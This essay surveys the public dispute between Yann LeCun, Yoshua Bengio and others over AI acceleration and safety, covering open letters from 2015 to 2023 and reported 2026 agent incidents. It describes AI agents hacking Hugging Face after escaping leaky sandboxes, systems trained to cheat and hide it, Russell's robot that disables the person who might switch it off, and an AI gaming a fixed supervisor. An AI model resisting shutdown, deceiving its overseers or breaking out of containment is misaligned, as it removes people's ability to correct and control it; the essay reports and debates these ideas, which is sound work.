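# Accelerationists and safety advocates in AI policy: the public disagreement between Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists, and its effect on governments

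## The two positions and what they disagree about

For about a decade, researchers, company leaders and officials have argued over how fast artificial intelligence should develop and whether governments should restrain it. Accelerationists hold that AI should advance as fast as possible with few restrictions, because they believe delay does more harm than it prevents. Safety advocates want policy to put preventing catastrophe from advanced AI first, even if that slows development. The best-known opponents are Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists who once worked together.

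By autumn 2026 LeCun and Bengio were very far apart. Forlini (2026), in Fortune's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun had "zero concerns" about a series of incidents with AI agents, systems that take many steps towards a goal, for example by using software tools. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He was not worried "at all" about human extinction. Fortune's headline combined the two answers, applying "zero concerns" to extinction. Later that autumn, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said that the urgent task was "to stop this crazy advance toward more and more capable systems". CBS News paraphrased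 this as a wish that companies, governments and laboratory employees stop developing ever more capable AI. Bengio left open the right form of pacing, the 2026 term for deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development by agreement or by law.

LeCun and Bengio owe their standing to work for which they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton. The award recognised "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing, according to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and a deep network has many layers of them. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. According to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, Hinton helped to develop backpropagation, which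 measures the error at the network's output and carries it back through the layers so that the network can correct itself. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which apply the same feature detector across a whole image. Bengio came up with word embeddings, which represent words as patterns of activity inside the network. Today's large language models (LLMs) build on this research. They are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks.

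LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's laboratory, and in the early 1990s he and Bengio worked together at Bell Labs. As late as 2019, their public views were still similar. LeCun told the same magazine that the smartest AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, and Bengio thought that human-level AI might take a very long time. Their disagreement developed later, as both watched the same systems improve.

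Officials who cannot judge the technical question themselves have reason to consult people with such a record, and they have consulted both men. LeCun, listed in the verbatim record as chief AI scientist at Meta and professor at New York University, briefed the UN Security Council in December 2024 at a meeting the United States convened. Bengio briefed it in September 2025, when he called on governments to exercise substantial oversight and control, according to the UN summary. He briefed it again in autumn 2026, as he recounts in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition Transformer covers in *The ball is in policymakers' hands*, and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to UN News (2026). In September 2026 Canada and Germany jointly awarded 300 million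 Canadian dollars to LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*.

Bengio is well ahead of LeCun in formal appointments. An invitation or a grant shows that officials took a scientist seriously, but not that they changed a decision because of him. Both men also have a stake in the debate. LeCun was a Meta employee when he spoke in 2024, and he now chairs AMI Labs, whose technology competes with LLMs. Bengio's organization, LawZero, needs funders who believe AI is dangerous.

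### The questions inside the dispute

The argument covers at least four questions: how soon AI will match human abilities, whether such systems would be hard to control, whether openness helps or harms, and what governments should do. People often treat these as one question with two answers, but answering one leaves the others largely open.

LeCun told the Security Council that there was "no question" that AI would at some point surpass human intellect, according to the United Nations account, but he doubts that LLMs will lead there. He thinks that human-level AI needs a world model, a learned internal model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. Many accelerationists expect human-level AI soon, from systems much like the present ones, and treat its nearness as a reason to hurry. People can also have high expectations of AI and still scorn the warnings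 about it. Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes" in September 2026, and he has signed a decree that renames AI "superintelligence". The Perfil column *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* describes the renaming as salesmanship.

Bengio has stopped tying the danger to a date. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across all kinds of tasks, was five to eight years away. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that days later Bengio called the idea of an AGI moment "meaningless". He said present systems are "jagged", extremely good at many complex tasks and really bad at many simple ones, and that the world might already contain AI with dangerous capabilities. If he is right about that, a long wait for AGI is little reassurance, and LeCun could be correct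 about the limits of LLMs but still mistaken about the risk.

The two positions disagree most directly about control of AI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is failing to do so. Part of the worry about losing control rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Bengio told CBS News that current training almost systematically produces systems that prefer cheating and hiding it to doing what people ask. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that an AI takeover was science fiction and that today's AI was not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

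The possible harms also differ in size. Catastrophic risk is the chance that misuse of AI, or loss of control over it, causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of institutions. Existential risk is the subset in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control over its future. Bengio told AFP that the destruction of humanity was an extreme case, and that the shutdown of a banking system would already be very serious. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched may therefore still want strict rules against AI attacks on banks or power grids.

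Someone who believes the incidents were preventable can consistently favor either strict liability for whoever failed to prevent them or leaving the companies alone. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, explains the Hugging Face attack much as LeCun does, and has called it the responsibility of OpenAI's management. Perfil's columnist thinks the two men draw opposite lessons: LeCun that there is nothing to fear, and Bessent that the companies must answer for the attack. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since LeCun also blames the companies' engineering.

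The dispute over openness concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, although the developer may withhold the code and data. Supporters value the chance for outsiders to inspect the models and for small firms to build on them. Opponents reply that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. LeCun supports openness and, according to Perfil, expects laws written in a panic to stifle open-source projects and small start-ups. Bengio's remarks complicate the case against openness. He said in February that closed models are also vulnerable to attack, and he told CBS News that models can leak and that others can copy the methods. If so, secrecy provides less safety than its defenders suppose, and the worry about openness becomes a worry about building the system at all.

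The remaining disagreement is about the law. At a DealBook panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in the training of frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). His objection is about enforcement, and someone who agrees with Hendrycks about the danger could still raise it. The usual reply is that only the largest training runs need to be monitored. Several laws therefore set a threshold in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

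LeCun opposes most regulation of AI research on other grounds. He worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). He does not reject every standard. In Seoul he said that AI development under proper safety standards would be safer than building jet aircraft. Aircraft makers work under compulsory certification, so his comparison is compatible with substantial regulation. Another question in the United States is whether the federal government or the states should act, because federal law can override state laws, which is known as pre-emption.

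The heads of the leading AI companies combine these answers in the way that most puzzles outsiders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have said that AI could cause a catastrophe, and both build it. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that by September 2026 they were among several executives who favoured a coordinated slowdown, while others resented the suggestion that companies could not ensure safety on their own. Their position is at least coherent, since someone who expects rivals or China to build dangerous systems anyway may prefer to build them first. Bengio rejects this reasoning because he thinks neither the United States nor China, nor any of the companies, is ready to build AI safely.

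Observers explain the executives' conduct in incompatible ways. Hinton told the Guardian that he thinks Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk understand the risks but do not care because they want the money, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). LeCun calls Amodei "deluded". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and suspects "ulterior reasons" behind the calls to slow down, according to *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026). None of them can know another man's motives, and Huang's own business depends on continued AI development. A little evidence for sincerity comes from employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who thought that things might well spiral out of control but stayed in their jobs, resigned to the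 race.

### The critics who put present harms first

Another group of researchers distrusts both camps. Its best-known member is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whose employment at Google ended in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. She and like-minded researchers work on harms that AI already causes, including surveillance, the treatment of low-paid workers who label data, and biased decisions about jobs, credit and policing. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from these problems, and that it flatters AI companies by implying that their products are powerful enough to end the world.

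*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes this quarrel as one between two stereotypes, "Ethics" and "Alignment", and traces much of it to one disagreement. Alignment researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Their critics consider this negligibly likely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. This leads the two groups to disagree about urgency, funding and whether the other side argues in good faith. They also differ in values, with Alignment giving great weight to future generations and Ethics to the people who bear the heaviest burdens now.

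Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the sharpest version of the charge. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism (the attempt to do the most good with given resources) and longtermism (roughly, the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today). They trace these ideas to eugenics and argue that they underlie both the wish to build AGI quickly and the fear of it. In their view, accelerationists and safety advocates both assume that the arrival of AGI is the central event of human history, an assumption outsiders should question.

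Bristow and colleagues collect two replies. One is that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and the other is that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The second seems to defeat the critique as an argument about risk, because where an idea came from does not determine whether an AI agent can escape its sandbox. The critique has more force as an argument about whose interests set the agenda, although Bristow and colleagues add that the critics themselves are unsure how many AI developers hold these beliefs. Some critics had dismissed LLMs as "spicy autocorrect", which is hard to maintain after the agent incidents of 2026, but their complaints about bias and low pay do not depend on how capable the systems are.

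Gebru's camp shares LeCun's suspicion of hype about LLMs but wants much more regulation than he does. It also shares Bengio's distrust of the companies but doubts the scenario he fears most. Bristow and colleagues list many such points of disagreement, including whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic and how much say people have over the course of technology. They find many thinkers whose combination of answers fits neither stereotype. They also mention other identities, including "d/acc", Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's programme for speeding up defensive technologies in particular.

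They worry that sorting people into two teams makes conflict worse and hides agreement, and they point out that the two stereotyped camps support many of the same policy proposals. They wrote about ethics and alignment rather than acceleration, but the argument applies to that debate too. It has one limit in politics, because a legislature must pass a bill or reject it, which puts people with quite different reasons on the same side.

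### The labels

"Doomer" is a mocking name for anyone who warns of catastrophe, and it fits few of the people it is used against. Hinton told the Guardian that he is not one. He does not think AI will necessarily wipe out humanity and still believes it could bring a bright future, although he suspects people may turn out to have been better off without it. Bengio calls himself an optimist by nature. Calling someone a doomer treats their estimate of risk as a flaw in their temperament and does not indicate what policy they want.

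"Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult from effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and explicitly advocates acceleration. People use it both for those who want a permanent ban on advanced AI and for those who only want an outside audit before a model goes on sale. Supporters of e/acc proudly call themselves accelerationists. Their opponents apply the term to almost anyone who objects to an AI law, but only some opponents of regulation belong to e/acc. The term fits LeCun badly because, although he argues against slowing AI development, he considers the LLMs that the industry is racing to enlarge a poor route to human-level AI.

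Milder terms are also a problem. Bristow and colleagues object to using "safety" to mean only work on extinction, because this implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it harms. "Alignment" does not specify whose intentions the system should follow, and developers, users and the wider public may have different intentions.

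## Shared letters and a first dispute, 2014 to 2022

LeCun and Bengio signed the same two statements about AI, one in 2015 and one in 2017. The Future of Life Institute organised both. The non-profit began work in 2014 and tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks.

### What the researchers signed

Galef (2015) announced the earlier open letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January 2015. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The number of signatories later passed 11,000.

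The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) said that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and that researchers should learn how to gain such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It recommended more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is close to what researchers now call alignment. An accompanying document gave examples of research that could start at once. The letter did not call for slower development or a new law, and it did not mention extinction.

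The institute's list of prominent signatories includes LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. It also includes Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superhuman AI for longer than almost anyone. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, is not on the list. The text committed its signatories to little, so people with views as different as Huang's and Yudkowsky's could sign it.

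The 2017 statement went further. It came out of a conference at Asilomar in California, the Future of Life Institute's second on the future of AI, according to its *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted the statement. They drew up a list of principles from existing reports, revised it after surveying the participants, and had small groups rewrite it at the conference. Then they polled everyone on each version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

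Several of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) could appear in a safety advocate's speech in 2026. Under these principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures". Principle 21 explicitly covers catastrophic and existential risks, and calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". This wording made the principle easier to sign, because expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Someone who thought the probability of extinction negligible could accept principle 21 and conclude that almost nothing needed doing.

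LeCun, Bengio and Russell signed the principles, as did Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Accounts of the principles do not usually name Hinton or Ng among the signatories. Some signatories had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit on AI's abilities, but disliked the hint that superhuman AI was close. He worried much more about job losses and terrorists using AI than about a system turning on people by itself. LeCun had an exchange with Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, during a panel on technical safety, according to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

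In an interview with Conn (2017), *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, Bengio explained why he signed. He confirmed that he had thought less about AI safety before the conference, and said Russell's technical proposals had impressed him. He objected to the principle that designers should be able to assure that a system's goals match human values. "Assured" was perhaps too strong, he said, because people have innate values that a machine may be unable to learn, and he would have preferred a promise to do one's best. He was already worried about people who might use AI irresponsibly or for personal gain. He also thought researchers should use their authority with politicians and the media, who in his view did not represent the field's opinions well.

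### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng was openly dismissive, saying in March 2015, two months after the first letter, that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) summarise the reasoning behind this attitude, which is that the future is too uncertain to consider such worries usefully and that more immediate, better-defined problems should come first.

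Russell replied that the comparison was false because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments were already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggested that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

This counts against the suggestion that AI is not heading towards anything dangerous, but less against the other half of Ng's view, that nobody can prepare for a machine whose design is unknown. Michael Littman, another computer scientist, put that half better in a 2015 interview when he compared safety research on human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI itself, and that researchers have already published a good deal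 of useful work. Their survey is partisan and sorts sceptical arguments by the type of mistake each supposedly makes. But their point about lead time seems right to the extent that the early work carries over to the systems people eventually build, and Littman's objection weakens once those systems exist.

### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a different objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion article that Scientific American published in September 2019. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which evolution gave to some social animals, including humans, because it helped them survive and reproduce. In their view, intelligence alone would not give a machine this drive, any more than horns give it to an animal, and engineers have no reason to build it in. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where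 Russell, Bengio, Zador and several others argued about it in the comments.

Russell answered that a machine needs no such drive to become dangerous. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Somebody nearby may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch off that person. Suppose the reward for delivering the coffee is 1, and *p* is the probability that the person switches the robot off first. The robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so whenever *p* is above zero, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. The robot would press it because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off, not out of hatred or a survival instinct.

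This is a simple example of instrumental convergence, since staying switched on helps with nearly any task, not only getting coffee. Another commenter gave the example of an AI that is told to make as much money as possible on the stock market and so would have reason to resist a shutdown and to gain power.

LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to design super-intelligent machines and stupid enough to give them terrible objectives without safeguards. He argued that designers would add a safeguard term to the objective. In the arithmetic above, this is a penalty *c* for harming a person, which lowers the expected reward for pressing the button to 1 − *c*. The robot leaves the button alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, any penalty above 1 prevents it from pressing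 the button. LeCun compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but nobody has a reason to build cars that way.

He also gave reasons not to fear the robot if the penalty failed. He argued that it would have no interest in preserving itself once it had delivered the coffee. If it misbehaved, its handlers could add new terms to its objective, much as education and law correct people, but more easily because they could change the objective directly. Any machine would also be vulnerable to physical attack. He claimed that a second machine built solely to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He added that instrumental goals were weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would also try to dominate.

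Zador thought Russell's solution was valid but strange, like answering "which two numbers add up to 4?" with 642 and −638. He argued that killing people would be risky for any robot that was not all-powerful, because they would fight back, and that an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

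Russell's main reply to LeCun was that nobody can write down the right objective in advance. He argued that a penalty covers only the harm its designers thought of, and a capable machine may find another. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell asked why, and said the company had chosen the wrong objective for a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because the company had corrected the bad side effects after they appeared. When LeCun said that existential threats had to be designed as such, Russell brought up climate change, which nobody had designed. Fossil-fuel companies had pursued profit and, in his account, outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them.

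Russell wanted researchers to abandon fixed objectives. He argued that a machine that is uncertain what people want has a reason to be cautious and to leave alone the parts of the world whose value to people it does not know. LeCun answered that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system to meet an objective, and it then carried out its task without pursuing the objective further. He said they were "arguing about the sex of angels" as long as nobody had even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine.

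Each side had proved less than it claimed. The orangutan example shows that some intelligent creatures do not seek to dominate, but not that a machine built to maximise a reward would resemble them. Russell's robot example is mathematically sound about the best plan under a given objective, but it does not establish that a trained system would find or follow that plan.

### Where Bengio stood, and what they left open

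Bengio acted partly as a moderator, summarising both cases and asking LeCun to respond to Russell. His own view lay between theirs. He agreed with LeCun that all this was far from the Terminator stories in the media, that such machines were not coming soon, and that people have more control over a machine's objective than over another person's. He thought it was reasonable to expect a solution to misalignment in future, but that nobody could be sure of one. He liked Russell's idea of building uncertainty into the objective and did not think it too early to start work. Years later he described this attitude to Turner in *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI*, saying he had known there were bad scenarios, "but I thought we'd figure it out".

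Bengio did challenge LeCun on one technical point. LeCun had suggested that a second AI could set the objectives of the first, a little like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one program produces outputs such as images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who had helped to invent the method, replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stays fixed while the other program optimises against it, that program ends up producing the same kind of output repeatedly. An AI trained against a fixed AI supervisor might likewise learn to satisfy the supervisor instead of doing what people wanted.

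LeCun described the remaining dispute fairly. He thought both sides might agree that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people must be able to change it. They differed on the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a "(somehow) un-modifiable" objective. LeCun thought this would take an extra blunder by the engineers. Russell's argument implies that none is needed, because a machine that pursues a fixed objective has a reason to stop anyone from changing it.

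They also did not resolve whether the early failures would be small enough to learn from. LeCun expected AI to improve as aircraft and cars had, through accidents and repairs. Bengio feared that as systems and organisations became more powerful, each mistake would do more harm and leave less time to react. They did not settle whether a guardian AI would protect people or be one more armed machine with a flawed objective, either. Bengio guessed that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not, but none of the three had stated a probability.

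LeCun and Bengio said little about the law. LeCun called designing good objectives for companies a matter of law, economics and policy. Bengio proposed financial penalties for companies that harm the common good without breaking an explicit rule. Neither suggested that governments should restrict AI development.

### GPT-2 and the governments

A more practical quarrel had begun that February, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a much smaller version and promised to watch what happened before releasing more. This was the first prominent public dispute over withholding a model on safety grounds. Critics, including Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and making it harder for academics to check its work. Defenders thought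 it sensible to practise caution on a weak model before a strong one arrived.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published a copy they had trained themselves. The critics had been right that the model was fairly harmless, and the copy suggested that one company's restraint would delay the availability of such a model by only a few months. But the harmless outcome does not show that waiting was foolish, since OpenAI had presented the danger as a possibility to be tested. No law required the company to publish the model or withhold it, so the decision was its own.

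Governments had heard the researchers' longer-term worries and mostly set them aside. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2016 report, a White House committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It therefore concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. The British government was more receptive. Its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 said the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, though it promised further assessment and no binding rules. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, set out five voluntary principles on matters such as discrimination and data privacy, none of which dealt with losing control of advanced AI.

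## Bengio's change of mind and the warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger language model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. From March to October 2023, researchers issued a series of public warnings with different signatories and demands. During the same months Bengio, who had mediated between LeCun and Russell in 2019, became LeCun's main opponent.

### The six-month pause

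The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the statements of 2015 and 2017, dated its next letter 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and if the companies did not agree to it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

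Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The total rose to 27,565 by 5 May and later reached 31,810. The best-known names included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and John Hopfield, a pioneer of neural networks. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of LLMs, also signed, so someone could have a low opinion of current systems and still support a pause. Three DeepMind researchers appear on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not.

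Bengio signed the letter and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), was also among those its staff consulted when they wrote it, along with Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The institute admitted that pranksters had added false names to the list of signatories before it could check them.

LeCun wrote on Twitter that he had not signed the letter and disagreed with its premise. On 7 April he and Andrew Ng argued against the pause in an online broadcast, where LeCun said he supported regulating products but not research and development. Hinton did not sign either. He told CNN in May that if Americans stopped, the Chinese would not, and that nobody could easily verify who had stopped. Gebru and her co-authors objected to the letter even though its first footnote cites their paper on the harms of language models. They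 wanted regulators to address what companies were already doing, and thought the letter's talk of powerful "digital minds" added to the hype.

In answer to some of the practical objections, the institute proposed using training compute as a rough measure of a system's power, so that a pause could apply to training runs above a threshold. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than that. A six-month pause was therefore probably too short to solve the problem. The better defence of the letter is that a pause might have shown that the companies could coordinate at all.

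No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. According to the Future of Life Institute, UNESCO used the letter within days to urge countries to adopt ethical rules for AI. This shows that the letter attracted attention, but UNESCO had already been promoting such rules.

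In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post from April, Bengio called the hope that companies would comply "slim" and said he had signed the letter to alert the public. His reasons were mostly political. Machines could now converse well enough to pass for people, which is what the Turing test measures, and someone could use them to manipulate voters. More powerful tools might also concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries. He denied that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and he distanced himself from longtermism because distant risks are more uncertain and people alive today are already suffering harm. He also suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation, since competition after ChatGPT rewarded the least careful.

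### Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google, where he had worked for a decade. He wanted to talk about AI's potential dangers, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. He told the Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He wrote on Twitter that Google had acted very responsibly, and that he had left so he could speak without considering the effect on the company.

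Hinton based his technical argument on a difference between brains and computers. People can pass knowledge to one another only slowly, through speech or writing, while identical copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned directly. Hinton thought this might make digital intelligence better than biological intelligence. Bengio took up the argument that summer.

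The next warning, a single sentence, came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and notable figures signed it, according to Obsolete, a newsletter and podcast about AI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the heads of three companies that the pause letter had asked to stop.

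Like the 2015 letter, the sentence committed its signatories to very little. It contained no probability, date or policy, so the executives could sign it and continue building AI. Still, after 30 May it was harder to claim that only outsiders who did not understand the technology feared extinction.

LeCun again refused to sign. He wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. Ng said that such risks made him think of pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that AI would be part of the solution to them. Some critics suspected the companies of advertising or of seeking regulatory capture. That might explain why executives signed, but it poorly explains why Hinton, who had just left Google, and many academics did.

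### Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio gave his fullest explanation in August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He described a change that took several months and began from a position close to LeCun's. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood the argument about misaligned machines. But he thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, that society would benefit greatly long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for systems whose methods were still unknown. He supported rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons, and continued his research.

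Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures, and he found them. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then seemed better at what psychologists call system 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate reasoning. He had considered this ability missing from neural networks and had written papers on how to supply it. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved the improvement mainly through more computing power, longer training and more or better data, rather than a new design.

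He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap to human-level AI. Since existing methods were getting closer too, he abandoned his old estimate. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, which from August 2023 means between 2028 and 2043. The estimate was his own judgement rather than the output of a model, and it rested partly on optimism about his research programme. People have often been too confident about such programmes, as Melanie Mitchell pointed out to him in June.

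Bengio then read more of the literature and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, although researchers, himself included, were racing to build one. Cheap additional training or a clever prompt could turn a harmless chatbot into a tool for attackers. AutoGPT, a program that made a language model work through a series of steps towards a goal, suggested that turning a chatbot into an agent would also be cheap.

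*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July, says that all three Turing laureates had revised their estimates of when machines would reach human-level competence. Timing alone therefore cannot explain why Bengio and LeCun came to disagree. LeCun remained calm because he expected engineers to control whatever they built, an expectation Bengio no longer held.

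Bengio also offered a psychological explanation for the disagreement among researchers. He argued that most people want to think their work does good, so they find comfort in reassuring arguments. He said he could not stop thinking about the future of his 20-month-old grandson. An opponent could argue that this concern biased him, since love for a grandchild is not evidence about neural networks, and Bengio accepted that he was probably biased too. He asked both camps to avoid certainty, and objected equally to announcing doom and to ridiculing other people's fears as science fiction.

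Reporters made the story more dramatic. A BBC headline on 31 May said Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, a statement he says he never made. Landymore, in *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*, quotes him as telling the BBC "You could say I feel lost" and adding that one has to keep going. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but Bengio may be disputing that he felt lost over his life's work. He says he meant that it is hard to question work on which one has built a career and an identity.

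In autumn 2026 Bengio told CBS News that he "should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier" and that he had focused on the good side of his work. He had already written in August 2023 that he had been wrong and short-sighted to ignore the possibility that others would misuse his research. He had discussed the arguments about AI's risks with Russell in 2019, and he regrets giving them so little weight while he thought the danger was remote.

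### How a rogue AI might arise

Bengio had published the technical argument in May, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, and tried to show, step by step, how people might come to build one. He said that no such system existed yet.

The first premise is that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. If people worked out the principles behind the brain's intelligence, they could build a computer that followed them. Bengio regards this as the scientific consensus, and LeCun agrees that machines can reach that level. Someone who rejects the premise must suppose either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it depends on the brain's material rather than its computations. Bengio also mentions consciousness,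 but the argument does not need it, because a machine could outwit people without feeling anything.

The second premise is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could copy itself onto other machines and combine what all the copies learn. It could also read much of the internet, while a person can read only a tiny part. In his August post Bengio added that speech carries about 39 bits per second, while computers exchange information many orders of magnitude faster. A brain uses far less power, though, at about 12 watts compared with around a million for a cluster of 10,000 specialised chips.

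The empirical facts about speed, copying and power are largely undisputed. Developers already train large networks across many machines. It is less certain how far these advantages would make computers superior in general. Bengio notes that evolution has given the brain useful shortcuts for learning that computers lack. Slow experiments would also limit the pace of research, however many copies of a scientist were working on it.

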